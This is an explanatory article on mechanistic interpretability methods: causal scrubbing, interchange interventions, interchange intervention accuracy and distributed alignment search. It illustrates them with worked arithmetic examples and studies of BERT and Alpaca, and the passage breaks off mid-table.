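# Testing hypothesized algorithms in neural networks with causal scrubbing and interchange interventions

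## From finding important components to testing an algorithm

Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions are ways to test a claim about which algorithm a neural network runs. A researcher writes the claim as a small computation with named steps and matches each step to a part of the network. They then run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with those from a different input, and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as the claimed algorithm predicts. A group at Stanford University developed interchange interventions from 2020 on. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing in 2022.

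Both procedures belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations by which a network produces its behaviour. The people who build a network design its training but do not choose what it learns, so they end up with a working program and no description of it. Stanford AI Lab notes in an introduction to the Stanford method that a network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the code can follow every arithmetic step. But following those steps would not show whether the network will work reliably on unfamiliar inputs, or whether it treats groups of people fairly. Answering those questions calls for a description with far fewer and more meaningful steps, and a way to check that the description is true of the network.

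### Networks as computational graphs

The *activation* of part of a network is the set of numbers that part produces while processing one input. Training fixes the network's weights, while activations differ from input to input. A *computational graph* is a diagram of a computation in which nodes are steps and edges show which results feed which steps. The same network can be drawn as many different graphs, because a node can stand for one neuron, a layer of thousands, or several operations combined. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) allows researchers to redraw the graph as long as the new version is *extensionally equivalent* to the old one, meaning that it gives the same outputs on the same inputs.

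Much of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Its layers update these vectors in turn. Within a layer, several *attention heads* work side by side, each moving information from some positions to others. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. None of these components overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and the running total is the *residual stream*. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the residual stream after layer $\ell$ as

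$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

Here $h_0$ represents the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the summed output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after those heads add their output.

Because the total is a sum, a researcher can replace one head's contribution while leaving the other terms alone. But later terms depend on earlier ones, because each component takes the total so far as input. Changing a head in layer 2 therefore changes the sum directly and also changes the input to everything in later layers. To separate these effects, researchers use *path patching*, which replaces what travels along a single edge of the graph and leaves the component's other connections intact.

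### Ablation and activation patching

The usual way to find out whether a component matters is to *ablate* it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative, and measure how much worse the network performs. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the dataset. Resampling ablation uses the component's activation on another input, drawn at random from the dataset, so the value is realistic but unrelated to the current input. Redwood Research prefers resampling, partly because zeros and means can put the network in off-distribution states, unlike any it reaches on ordinary inputs.

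Ablations have supported some of the field's best-known results. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum studied a small network that does modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and concluded that it relies on a few key frequencies. Zeroing those frequencies greatly raised the network's loss (a measure of its error), while zeroing other frequencies at random had no effect. Another team studied how the language model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence that mentions two people, a task called indirect object identification. They instead ablated everything outside their proposed set of components, setting it to its mean, to see whether the remaining components could still do the task.

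*Activation patching* usually takes its replacement from a chosen contrast. The researcher runs the network on an input and on an altered version of it, then reruns the original with one component's activation taken from the altered run. Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ as

$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation, and $M$ is a score such as how strongly the network favours the right answer over a wrong one. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, identify this quantity with the *indirect effect* of causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for measuring how much of a cause's influence passes through some intermediate. They count zeros and means as further choices of replacement value, which makes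 ablation and patching versions of one operation.

A high score is causal evidence that a component matters for a behaviour. Researchers use many such scores to assemble a *circuit*, a subgraph that they think produces the behaviour. The circuit is necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when all activations outside the circuit are replaced with those from another input. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in behaviour. Even a circuit that accounted for all of the variance would only identify the parts and their connections, without showing what each step computes.

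### The same component in two different networks

Two neurons can get the same importance score even though they compute different things. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) describes a network that adds four digits using two working neurons. The first neuron adds the first two digits, the second adds the last two, and the output is the sum of both neurons. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), each neuron has the value 7 and the output is 14. Integrated gradients, a method that gives each neuron a single score for its contribution to the output, assigns 7 to both.

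Call this network A, and compare it with a network B whose first neuron adds the first and third digits and whose second neuron adds the second and fourth. A and B are extensionally equivalent. If the digits are random and independent, zeroing the first neuron lowers the output by 9 on average in both networks. Mean and resampling ablation don't distinguish the networks either, because the sum of any two random digits has the same distribution. A researcher who compared average damage under every ablation described above would correctly find the first neuron equally important in A and B, but would not learn which digits it adds.

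We can tell the two networks apart by swapping in a value and predicting the result. Suppose we run each network on (3, 4, 5, 2), but set the first neuron to the value it takes on (1, 1, 8, 8). In network A, the first neuron now holds 1 + 1 = 2, the other still holds 5 + 2 = 7, and the output is 9. In network B, the first neuron holds 1 + 8 = 9, the other still holds 4 + 2 = 6, and the output is 15. This is the same operation as a resampling ablation, but we learn more from it because we first use a stated algorithm to predict the output, whereas an ablation study records only how much performance drops.

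Researchers can test what a neuron encodes by training a *probe*, a small model that recovers some quantity from activations, but a probe can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use to compute its output. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, with hidden neurons that hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. A probe recovers *i* + *j* perfectly from the first neuron and *k* from the third, which suggests that the network adds *i* and *j* first and then adds *k*. But only the neuron that holds the full sum affects the output. The output weights on the other two are zero, so swapping either one's activation would not change the result.

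### What a hypothesis has to specify

To predict the result of a swap, a researcher has to specify the intermediate variables, the rules that combine them, and where the network stores each variable, not just identify an important component. The variables and rules form the *hypothesized algorithm*, a small computational graph. The list of storage locations is the *alignment*. For a network that adds *x*, *y* and *z*, Geiger and colleagues propose an algorithm that first computes *S* = *x* + *y*, keeps *w* = *z* separately, and then outputs *S* + *w*. Their alignment places *S* at location *L*₁ in the network and *w* at location *L*₂.

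The alignment does not have to specify which activation pattern represents each value, such as a sum of 6 at *L*₁, because the replacement activations come from running the network on other inputs.

Both tests rely on the fact that a hypothesis determines which activations are interchangeable. Suppose *L*₁ holds *x* + *y* and nothing else that the network uses. If we run the network on (1, 5, 2) but replace *L*₁'s activation with the one from (4, 2, 9), the output should still be 8, because the first two numbers sum to 6 in both inputs and the different third number shouldn't affect *L*₁. If the replacement comes from an input whose first two numbers sum to 9, the output should rise by 3.

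Causal scrubbing uses only swaps that should make no difference to the network's behaviour. Redwood Research says a hypothesis defines which activations a researcher can resample without affecting behaviour. The researcher resamples those activations and measures how much of the network's performance remains. Interchange interventions also include swaps that should change the output. The researcher makes the matching swap in the hypothesized algorithm to predict the network's output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

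The edges a hypothesis omits are also claims. In the three-number example, no edge runs from *z* to *S*. The network's wiring may well connect *z* to *L*₁, and the activation there may correlate with *z*, but the hypothesis implies that any information about *z* at *L*₁ doesn't affect the output. The hypothesized algorithm can therefore be very sparse even when the network is densely connected. A detailed hypothesis can also fail in more ways than a vague one, because each further claim about what doesn't matter to a component's role permits further swaps.

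### Where the two tests came from

The theory predates its use on neural networks. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) asked when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one, such as when an account of human behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires is faithful to one in terms of neurons. A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, plus a rule for what happens when someone sets a variable by hand. A deterministic causal model without loops is the same as a computational graph.

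In one of their examples, 99 voters fall into three groups and a campaign can run two advertisements. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with three group totals and the overall count with the name of the winner. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and then summarising the outcome must give the same result as running it in the coarse model. This agreement between interventions at the two levels is the core of *causal abstraction*. It depends on which interventions the modeller allows, because setting the vote of voter 3 alone has no obvious counterpart among the group totals. It also depends on the grouping, because a modeller cannot merge three variables into their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

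Beckers and Halpern considered an earlier definition, by Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, too permissive because it could relate models that differ in important ways. They developed a series of stricter definitions, ending with *constructive abstraction*, which divides the detailed variables into groups and maps each group to one coarse variable. This definition suits neural networks well because the groups can be sets of neurons, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still treats it as perhaps the paradigm case.

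The Stanford work began with *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Being a poodle implies being a dog, but negation reverses the inference, so not being a dog implies not being a poodle. The paper used interventions, probes and behavioural tests, and found evidence that a model based on Google's transformer BERT at least partly implements an algorithm for this reversal. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues connected the interventions to constructive abstraction and set out a general method of stating a causal model, searching for an alignment, and testing it with interchange interventions.

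Redwood Research came to the problem largely independently. It was dissatisfied with how its own field checked results, because researchers judged each explanation by ad hoc methods that required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour. It wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a program automatically checks whether code has the properties its author claims. The team said the GPT-2 study of indirect object identification had strongly influenced it, and presented causal scrubbing as a generalised form of ablation.

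Geiger (2025) and co-authors later gave the two lines of research a common vocabulary by describing causal scrubbing, activation patching and causal mediation analysis in terms of causal abstraction. Barez and colleagues list causal scrubbing and interchange interventions together as popular ways to check whether a proposed circuit causes a behaviour.

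## How an interchange intervention tests one step of an algorithm

Take again a network that correctly adds three numbers, here called *a*, *b* and *c*. The hypothesis is that it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c* and keeps the first sum at one site, such as a group of neurons in a hidden layer. An interchange intervention takes two inputs: a *base input*, which the network processes, and a *source input*, which supplies the replacement activation. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, the test goes as follows:

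1. Choose a variable in the hypothesized algorithm, here *S* = *a* + *b*, and the site *L* where the hypothesis places it.
2. Run the network on the source input and record the activation at *L*.
3. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the activation at *L* with the recorded one, and let the later layers finish the computation.
4. Make the matching swap in the algorithm. *S* is 3 on the base and 9 on the source, so replace the 3 with 9. The algorithm now returns 9 + 3 = 12.
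5. Compare the two outputs.

If the network also outputs 12, the swap supports the hypothesis. If *L* instead holds *b* + *c*, the swap brings in 5 + 7 = 12 from the source, and the network adds the base's *a* and outputs 13.

### Which pairs of inputs test anything

With (4, 5, 6) as the source instead, the algorithm still predicts 12. But a site that holds *b* + *c* now contributes 5 + 6 = 11, and adding the base's 1 also gives 12, so this pair can't separate the two hypotheses. In general, the first hypothesis predicts *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* and the second predicts *a* + *b*′ + *c*′, where the primes mark the source's numbers. The predictions are equal whenever *a* and *c* change by the same amount, and here both rise by 3. Geiger and colleagues happened to use this pair to illustrate the method in 2021. Stanford AI Lab later used a base of (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which separates the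 hypotheses because they predict 14 and 12.

The table shows what the network would output on the base (1, 2, 3) after a swap at *L*, depending on what *L* holds.

| What *L* holds | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (2, 1, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b*, as hypothesized | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| *b* + *c* | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| The full sum | 16 | 15 | 11 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

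The swap in the last column should leave the output unchanged, because *a* + *b* is 3 on both inputs. It detects a site that carries too much information, but not an idle one. To catch an idle site, the researcher needs a pair for which the swap should change the output. A good set of pairs includes both kinds. It also varies *c*, because a site that holds the full sum passes every swap in which *c* is the same on both inputs.

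Random pairs rule out most wrong sites when the output can take many values. If all the numbers are random digits, a site that holds *b* + *c* agrees with the hypothesis on only 6.7% of pairs, as does an idle site, and a site that holds the full sum agrees on 10%. But many tasks have only two possible answers. If the algorithm predicts a changed answer on half of the pairs, an idle site agrees with it on the other half.

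### Interchange intervention accuracy

Written as a formula, IIA is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbb{1}\big[N_{L\leftarrow s}(b) = A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

Here *P* is a set of base–source pairs. $N_{L\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on base *b* when the activation at site *L* is replaced with the one from source *s*, and $A_{X\leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's output on *b* when the value of variable *X* is replaced with the one from *s*. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. When every source is the same as its base, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is how often the network and the algorithm agree on ordinary inputs.

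*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), gives an example where a network's IIA is lower than its accuracy on ordinary inputs. The network is tiny, with two true-or-false inputs, and the algorithm has two intermediate variables. The four possible inputs make 16 ordered pairs for each variable, or 32 swaps in total. The network answers all four inputs correctly, but its output differs from the algorithm's on six of the swaps, so its IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. A training update that pushes the network towards the algorithm's answer on one of the failed swaps raises IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers to the four ordinary inputs.

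IIA depends heavily on the choice of *P*. The idle site in a two-answer task scores about 50% on random pairs and 0% on pairs for which the answer should change, so a reported IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers chose their pairs. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) defines IIA over every combination of a base with one source per variable. With 1,000 inputs and two variables, that would take a billion runs, so researchers have to sample combinations for all but small tasks.

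### The commuting condition

IIA estimates how nearly a stricter relation holds. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if interventions on the two always correspond. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(A_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention *i* on the network. *Solve* returns the value of every variable in a model once the intervention has run its course. The function *τ* translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and *ω* translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm.

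In the addition example, *i* means running the network on (1, 2, 3) with *L* set to its activation from (4, 5, 7). If we intervene on the network and then translate, the activation at *L* becomes *S* = 9, the activation at the site for the third number becomes 3, and the output becomes 12. If we first translate the intervention into "set *S* to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3)" and then run the algorithm, we also get 9, 3 and 12. Mathematicians say that such a diagram *commutes* because both routes give the same result. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* treats this equation as the fundamental rule behind all the varieties of abstraction it compares.

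A plausible algorithm can give the right answer on every input and still fail the condition. For example, the 2025 paper includes a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers *x* and *y*. One hidden neuron holds *x* − *y*, or 0 if that is negative. Another holds *y* − *x*, or 0 if that is negative, and a third holds *x* + *y*. The output is half the sum of the three, which always equals the larger number. One plausible algorithm that fails is to check which number is larger and return it, with the first two neurons together storing the result of the check.

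To test this, we can take (3, 5) as the base and (10, 1) as the source, and replace the base's values for the first two neurons with the source's. These neurons now hold 9 and 0, the third still holds 8, and the network outputs 8.5. In the algorithm, the same intervention sets the intermediate variable to "the first number is larger", so the algorithm returns 3. The outputs differ because the neurons store the size of the gap as well as its direction, and the network uses the size. Geiger and colleagues present the which-is-larger algorithm as an abstraction of this network, but the swap shows that it violates their own condition. An algorithm that keeps the size of the gap as its intermediate variable would correctly predict 8.5.

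The translation *τ* comes from ordinary runs of the network. The activation of *L* on the input (4, 5, 7), for example, translates to *S* = 9. If two inputs produce the same activation at *L* but have different values of *S*, no consistent translation exists and the abstraction fails. A researcher could write any numbers into *L*, but an activation that no input produces has no translation, and so no meaning in the algorithm.

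### Why a perfect score on outputs is not enough

The commuting condition covers every variable, whereas IIA compares only outputs. Researchers already agree on what an output means, such as a digit or a label, but the meaning of an intermediate activation is part of what they are testing. A swap may also produce activations at later sites that no ordinary input produces, and these have no translation into the algorithm's variables. Some researchers now include the restriction to outputs in their definition of abstraction. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, counts an algorithm as an abstraction of a language model when every matching pair of swaps gives the same output.

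But an algorithm can get 100% on outputs and still misdescribe what the site holds. Suppose the task is to say whether *a* + *b* + *c* is odd or even. The hypothesis is that the network computes the sum *a* + *b* at *L*, adds *c*, and checks whether the result is odd. But *L* actually holds only a 0 or a 1, for whether *a* + *b* is even or odd, and the network combines that with *c*. Whichever source we choose, the network and the algorithm both output whether *a*′ + *b*′ + *c* is odd, so IIA is 100% over all possible pairs. However, *L* has the same activation on (1, 2, 3), where *a* + *b* is 3, as on (3, 4, 3), where it is 7. The sum therefore can't be recovered from *L*, and the full condition fails.

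In the 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues proved that for an algorithm with one intermediate variable, agreement on every swap establishes constructive abstraction, the strict form of causal abstraction that Beckers and Halpern defined. The proof assumes that each activation at *L* corresponds to a single value of the variable, which isn't true of the odd-or-even network. Comparing outputs also can't test a hypothesized step that never affects the output.

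A high IIA therefore supports a claim about how the site affects the answer. In the example, it shows that the network uses *L* the way the algorithm uses *a* + *b*, as far as one can tell from the output. Researchers often care most about this part of the hypothesis, but a high IIA doesn't show that the network computed the sum.

### Negation in BERT

Geiger and colleagues ran the first interchange interventions in their 2020 study of negation in BERT. They built MoNLI, a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs in which the second sentence replaces one noun in the first with a more general or more specific one. Some pairs contain "not", which reverses the inference, so "not holding plants" implies "not holding flowers". The model has to label each pair "entailment" or "neutral".

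A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset got 94.4% of the pairs without negation right but only 2.2% of those with it, so it was treating negated sentences as if the "not" were absent. The team then trained it further on negated examples that left out some nouns. The resulting model, whose internals they examined, reached 90.0% accuracy on negated sentences containing those nouns.

The hypothesized algorithm has one intermediate variable, the relation between the two nouns. It determines whether the first noun is more specific or more general than the second, reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not", and returns the result. For example, suppose the base input is a negated pair about trees and elms. "Tree" is more general than "elm" and "not" reverses the relation, so the label is "entailment". The source input is a pair about pugs and dogs, in which the first noun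 is more specific than the second. If the activation copied from the source into the base encodes the relation, BERT's output for the base pair should change to "neutral".

The team considered 36 places where BERT might store the relation, three positions in each of its 12 layers: the two nouns and a special token at the start of the input. They tried a random selection of swaps at all 36 places and picked the most promising, the third layer at the position of the second sentence's noun. They then ran a swap there for every ordered pair of examples, about 7 million swaps.

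BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, but a greedy search, which builds up a set without trying every possibility, found subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm. If swaps had affected the output at random, the expected number of such subsets with more than 20 examples would have been below 10⁻⁸.

Random effects are an easy baseline to beat, though, because even a site with no effect would do far better. Half of the examples in MoNLI share the same noun relation, and the algorithm predicts no change for any swap among them, so such a site would pass on all of those that BERT labels correctly. But each of the four subsets also contained many pairs for which the swap changed BERT's answer, which rules out a site with no effect.

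Together, the subsets hold at most 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset, and swaps within them make up at most 0.24% of the 7 million swaps. The largest subset includes only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, which the team took as a sign that the subset is a coherent region of meaning and not a random sample. This narrow range also means that the evidence for the algorithm comes from a small part of the vocabulary.

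The true extent could be larger, because the search was exhaustive at only one location, BERT might store the relation in different places for different inputs, and a greedy search can miss bigger subsets. The paper concludes that the match is partial, which is about the strongest claim these numbers support.

The team also trained probes at the same 36 places. The probes recovered the noun relation at 34 of them, so judging by the probes alone, BERT could have been storing it at almost any of them.

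### Quantifiers, and the largest agreeing subset

In 2021 Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a harder dataset, MQNLI, whose sentences combine quantifiers such as "every" and "no" with negation, adjectives and adverbs. An algorithm generates the correct labels by working up a tree. For example, it finds the relation between the two sentences' object nouns, then between the noun phrases that contain them, then between the verb phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences. The team asked whether a trained network had learned to work the same way.

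They compared BERT, which got 88.5% of the hardest test set right, with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in sequence, which got 46.3%. They tested one step of the tree at a time, using a simplified algorithm that keeps a single intermediate relation and computes the answer from it. For each step, they searched 11 of BERT's layers at a limited set of positions, mainly those of the words the step concerns. There were 154 combinations of step and layer, and each took more than an hour on average. At every location searched, they ran a million swaps, one for each ordered pair from 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly.

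To measure partial success, they treated each example as a point in a graph and joined two points if the swaps between them agreed in both directions. A *clique* is a set of points that are all joined to one another. Every swap within a clique agrees, so the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network on those inputs. For each step, the team reported the largest clique they found at any location, provided that it contained at least one pair for which the algorithm predicts a changed answer.

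BERT had a sizeable subset of this kind for nearly every step, while the BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. The proviso is lenient, since a single pair with a changed answer satisfies it and the rest of a clique could be swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. Taking the best result over many locations also inflates the score. Both networks went through the same kind of search, so comparing them is more informative than the size of any one clique.

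The hardest version of MQNLI requires training on labelled phrases as well as whole sentences, so BERT had already been trained to predict the relations that the team later looked for inside it. Without the phrase examples, its test accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment shows that BERT reused these relations to compute its answer about the whole sentence, at least on some inputs, but it doesn't show that a network would learn the tree without phrase labels. However, the BiLSTM was trained on the same phrase labels, so the labels alone don't explain BERT's larger subsets.

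This study gives the clearest contrast with probing. For the relation between the object noun phrases, probes succeeded at almost every location the team examined. Swaps that should change the answer succeeded at only a few, and the largest clique was in the fourth layer, at the position of the first sentence's object adjective. Much of the information a probe can read from BERT evidently does not play this causal role in its answer. The drawback of interchange interventions is that researchers must search for the right location, and a failed swap may only mean that they picked the wrong one. Later methods learn the location by gradient descent.

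Most later papers report IIA instead of cliques, which loses some information. Suppose a network follows the algorithm on 90% of inputs, and every swap involving one of the other 10% fails. Its IIA is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Another network could have the same IIA with its failures scattered over all inputs, and then a researcher could not say where the hypothesis holds, as they could for the first network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) returns to agreeing subsets, arguing that IIA does not show how failures are distributed over the inputs.

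### The general theory

The 2025 paper by Geiger and colleagues extends the swaps and the theory behind them. Its running example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. The algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the two results. If the base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square, the first pair matches, the second does not, and the answer is "false". If the second pair in the source input matches, swapping in the result of that check should change the answer to "true".

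A swap from one source tests each check separately. The hypothesis also implies that we can set both checks at once from different inputs. A *multi-source* intervention does this by taking the first check's activation from one source and the second's from another. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, so the number of possible tests grows from 6,561 base–source pairs to 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources. For this example, the team set a small network's weights by hand so that it follows the algorithm, and checked by computer that the full commuting condition holds, including for the intermediate variables.

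In a *recursive* intervention, we copy an activation from a run that already contains a swap. For example, an algorithm might add four numbers by computing *S* = *a* + *b*, then *T* = *S* + *c*, then the output *T* + *d*. To test whether *S* feeds into *T*, we run the network on (1, 2, 3, 4) with the activation for *S* taken from a run on (4, 5, 0, 0). If it does, the site for *T* should now represent 9 + 3 = 12, and copying its activation into a run on (0, 0, 0, 5) should give an output of 17. If the network instead computes *T* directly from the inputs and ignores the site for *S*, the copied activation represents 6 and the output is 11. We still look only at outputs, but we learn how one intermediate step affects another. Path patching is an intervention of this kind.

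Networks often spread several of an algorithm's variables over the same neurons, but earlier theory assumed that each variable had its own set. The 2025 paper therefore allows interventions that change part of what a neuron holds. In its example, a variable holds 347, and setting the tens digit to 9 gives 397. Such interventions treat each digit as a separate variable. Setting two different digits gives the same result in either order, and setting the same digit twice keeps only the later value. The paper proves that interventions with these two properties have the same algebraic structure as ordinary ones that fix whole variables, so the commuting condition applies to them unchanged.

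The paper also turns the all-or-nothing condition into a family of scores. A researcher chooses how to compare the two final states, how often each intervention should occur, and how to summarise the results. IIA is the version that checks whether the outputs are identical and takes the average. An earlier proposal by Beckers and colleagues takes the largest discrepancy instead. The two scores can lead to opposite conclusions about the same network. If an algorithm mispredicts one swap in a hundred, its IIA is 99%, but a researcher who needs the description to hold on every input has a counterexample.

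## Learning where a hypothesized variable is stored

The early studies of BERT tried one location after another and swapped everything stored there. This works if the network stores each variable in a separate location. But a network can spread a variable over many neurons and use the same neurons for other variables, so swapping one neuron moves parts of several variables. Similarly, if three attention heads each supply part of a variable, swapping one head changes only that part.

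*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) avoids this problem by looking for directions in a layer instead of individual neurons. It learns the directions by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step and is also used to train networks. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the method and illustrated it with a network small enough to check by hand.

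### A variable spread over two neurons

The network takes two inputs, *p* and *q*, which are each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold

$$H_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad H_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and it answers "true" if $H_1 + H_2$ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that the network stores *p* in the first neuron and *q* in the second, and outputs "true" if both are 1. To test the first variable, they take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the algorithm, the swap changes *p* from 0 to 1, so the output becomes "true". In the network, the swap changes the first neuron from −0.34 to 0.60 while the second stays at 0.94, so the sum is 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

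The algorithm is right, but the alignment is wrong. The neurons hold *p* and *q* rotated by 20°, so each neuron mixes the two. Rotating back recovers them:

$$0.94H_1 + 0.34H_2 = p, \qquad -0.34H_1 + 0.94H_2 = q$$

In these coordinates, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts.

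The neuron-by-neuron alignment fails on only 2 of the 32 possible swaps, so its IIA is 94%. The rotated alignment passes all 32.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

In a layer with hundreds or thousands of neurons, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS represents it as an orthogonal matrix $R$, which turns activations without stretching them. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and the source, the swap produces

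$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\big(P_k R\,h_s + (I - P_k) R\,h_b\big)$$

Here $P_k$ keeps the first *k* coordinates and zeroes the rest, while $I - P_k$ zeroes the first *k* and keeps the rest. The formula rotates both activations, takes the first *k* coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back so that later layers can use it. The matrix $R$ is the *alignment map*, which re-expresses a layer's activations so that one block of coordinates holds one variable. Those *k* coordinates span a *subspace* of the layer. An algorithm with two variables needs two blocks, and each can take its values from a different source.

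Training adjusts $R$ to minimise

$$\sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{R,k \leftarrow s}(b),\; A_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

where *N* and *A* are the outputs after matching swaps, as in the formula for IIA. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the algorithm's answer. Unlike IIA, it changes smoothly, which gradient descent requires. The network's own weights stay fixed throughout.

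The researcher still has to choose the layer and *k*, but not the neurons. An exhaustive search for 16 neurons out of 32 would have to test about 600 million combinations, whereas DAS learned a rotation in about eight minutes.

### The hierarchical equality experiment

The first full test used the task with two pairs of objects, (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). This time the network learned the task from examples. It had three layers of 16 or 32 neurons, and each object was a random vector. The trained network answered perfectly even for objects that were not in its training data.

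The team compared three algorithms that solve the task. One checks each pair and compares the two results. Another stores only the result of the first check and computes everything else in the final step. A third stores only the identity of the first object. The table gives the IIA that DAS reached for each.

| Neurons per layer | Subspace size | Both checks, layer 1 | Both checks, layer 2 | Both checks, layer 3 | First check only, layer 1 | First object, layer 1 |
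|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 88% | 51% | 50% | 85% | 51% |
| 16 | 2 | 97% | 54% | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| 16 | 8 | 100% | 57% | 50% | 90% | 52% |
| 32 | 2 | 93% | 63% | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| 32 | 4 | 97% | 63% | 49% | 94% | 51% |
| 32 | 16 | 99% | 67% | 53% | 99% | 49% |
| Search over neurons | – | 60% | 56% | 52% | 64% | 50% |
| Neurons nearest to the learned directions | – | 73% | 56% | 48% | 60% | 46% |

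Guessing gives about 50%, so a rotation can isolate the results of the checks in the network's first layer, but not the first object's identity. The high scores for "both checks" and "first check only" don't conflict, because a network that computes both checks also computes the first. Alignments with whole neurons score much lower. The search over neurons missed an alignment that scored 73%, because it tried only blocks of adjacent neurons.

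By layer 3, DAS finds neither check. The network may have merged them into the answer, or it may store them in a form that no rotation can separate. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) found that the differences between layers disappear with non-linear alignment maps, but these maps also score over 80% on untrained networks.

The scores in the table come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, and each is the best of three runs. In a check that ran DAS on untrained networks, IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small but rose when the layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. With that many random directions available, DAS can find some that steer the output.

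### A relation, or the words it relates

The team also returned to MoNLI and its algorithm for negation. In the 2020 study, BERT had matched this algorithm only within small subsets of examples. DAS reached 100% IIA in a BERT model that solved the task perfectly. It used 256 dimensions for the relation between the nouns and 256 for negation, all in the ninth layer at the special token that starts the input. The nearest alignment of these variables to whole neurons scored 51%.

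The subspace found for the relation evidently stores the two nouns instead, and later layers can work out the relation from them. When the team fixed the learned rotation and trained a second one inside that subspace to find the identity of a noun, it reached 98%. IIA alone cannot distinguish these cases, because swapping both nouns has the same effect on the answer as swapping the relation. In the hierarchical equality network, the same search for an object's identity inside the first check's subspace scored about 50%, which is good evidence that the first layer had already computed the equality.

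### Scaling up to Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters that Stanford had trained to follow instructions. Trying every subspace size would have been too slow, so their version, *Boundless DAS*, learns the size too. It gives each rotated coordinate *i* a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - c_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

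where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The weight is the share of the coordinate that comes from the source. It is close to 1 between the boundaries $c_1$ and $c_2$ and close to 0 outside them. Training adjusts the boundaries together with the rotation while lowering $\beta$, which makes the edges sharper. For the final test, the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

The task was to say whether a price lies within a stated range, such as $2.50 to $7.50. Alpaca got 85% of these questions right. The team tested four algorithms. The table compares each one's best IIA over all layers and positions with typical scores for a random rotation.

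| Algorithm | What it stores | Best IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
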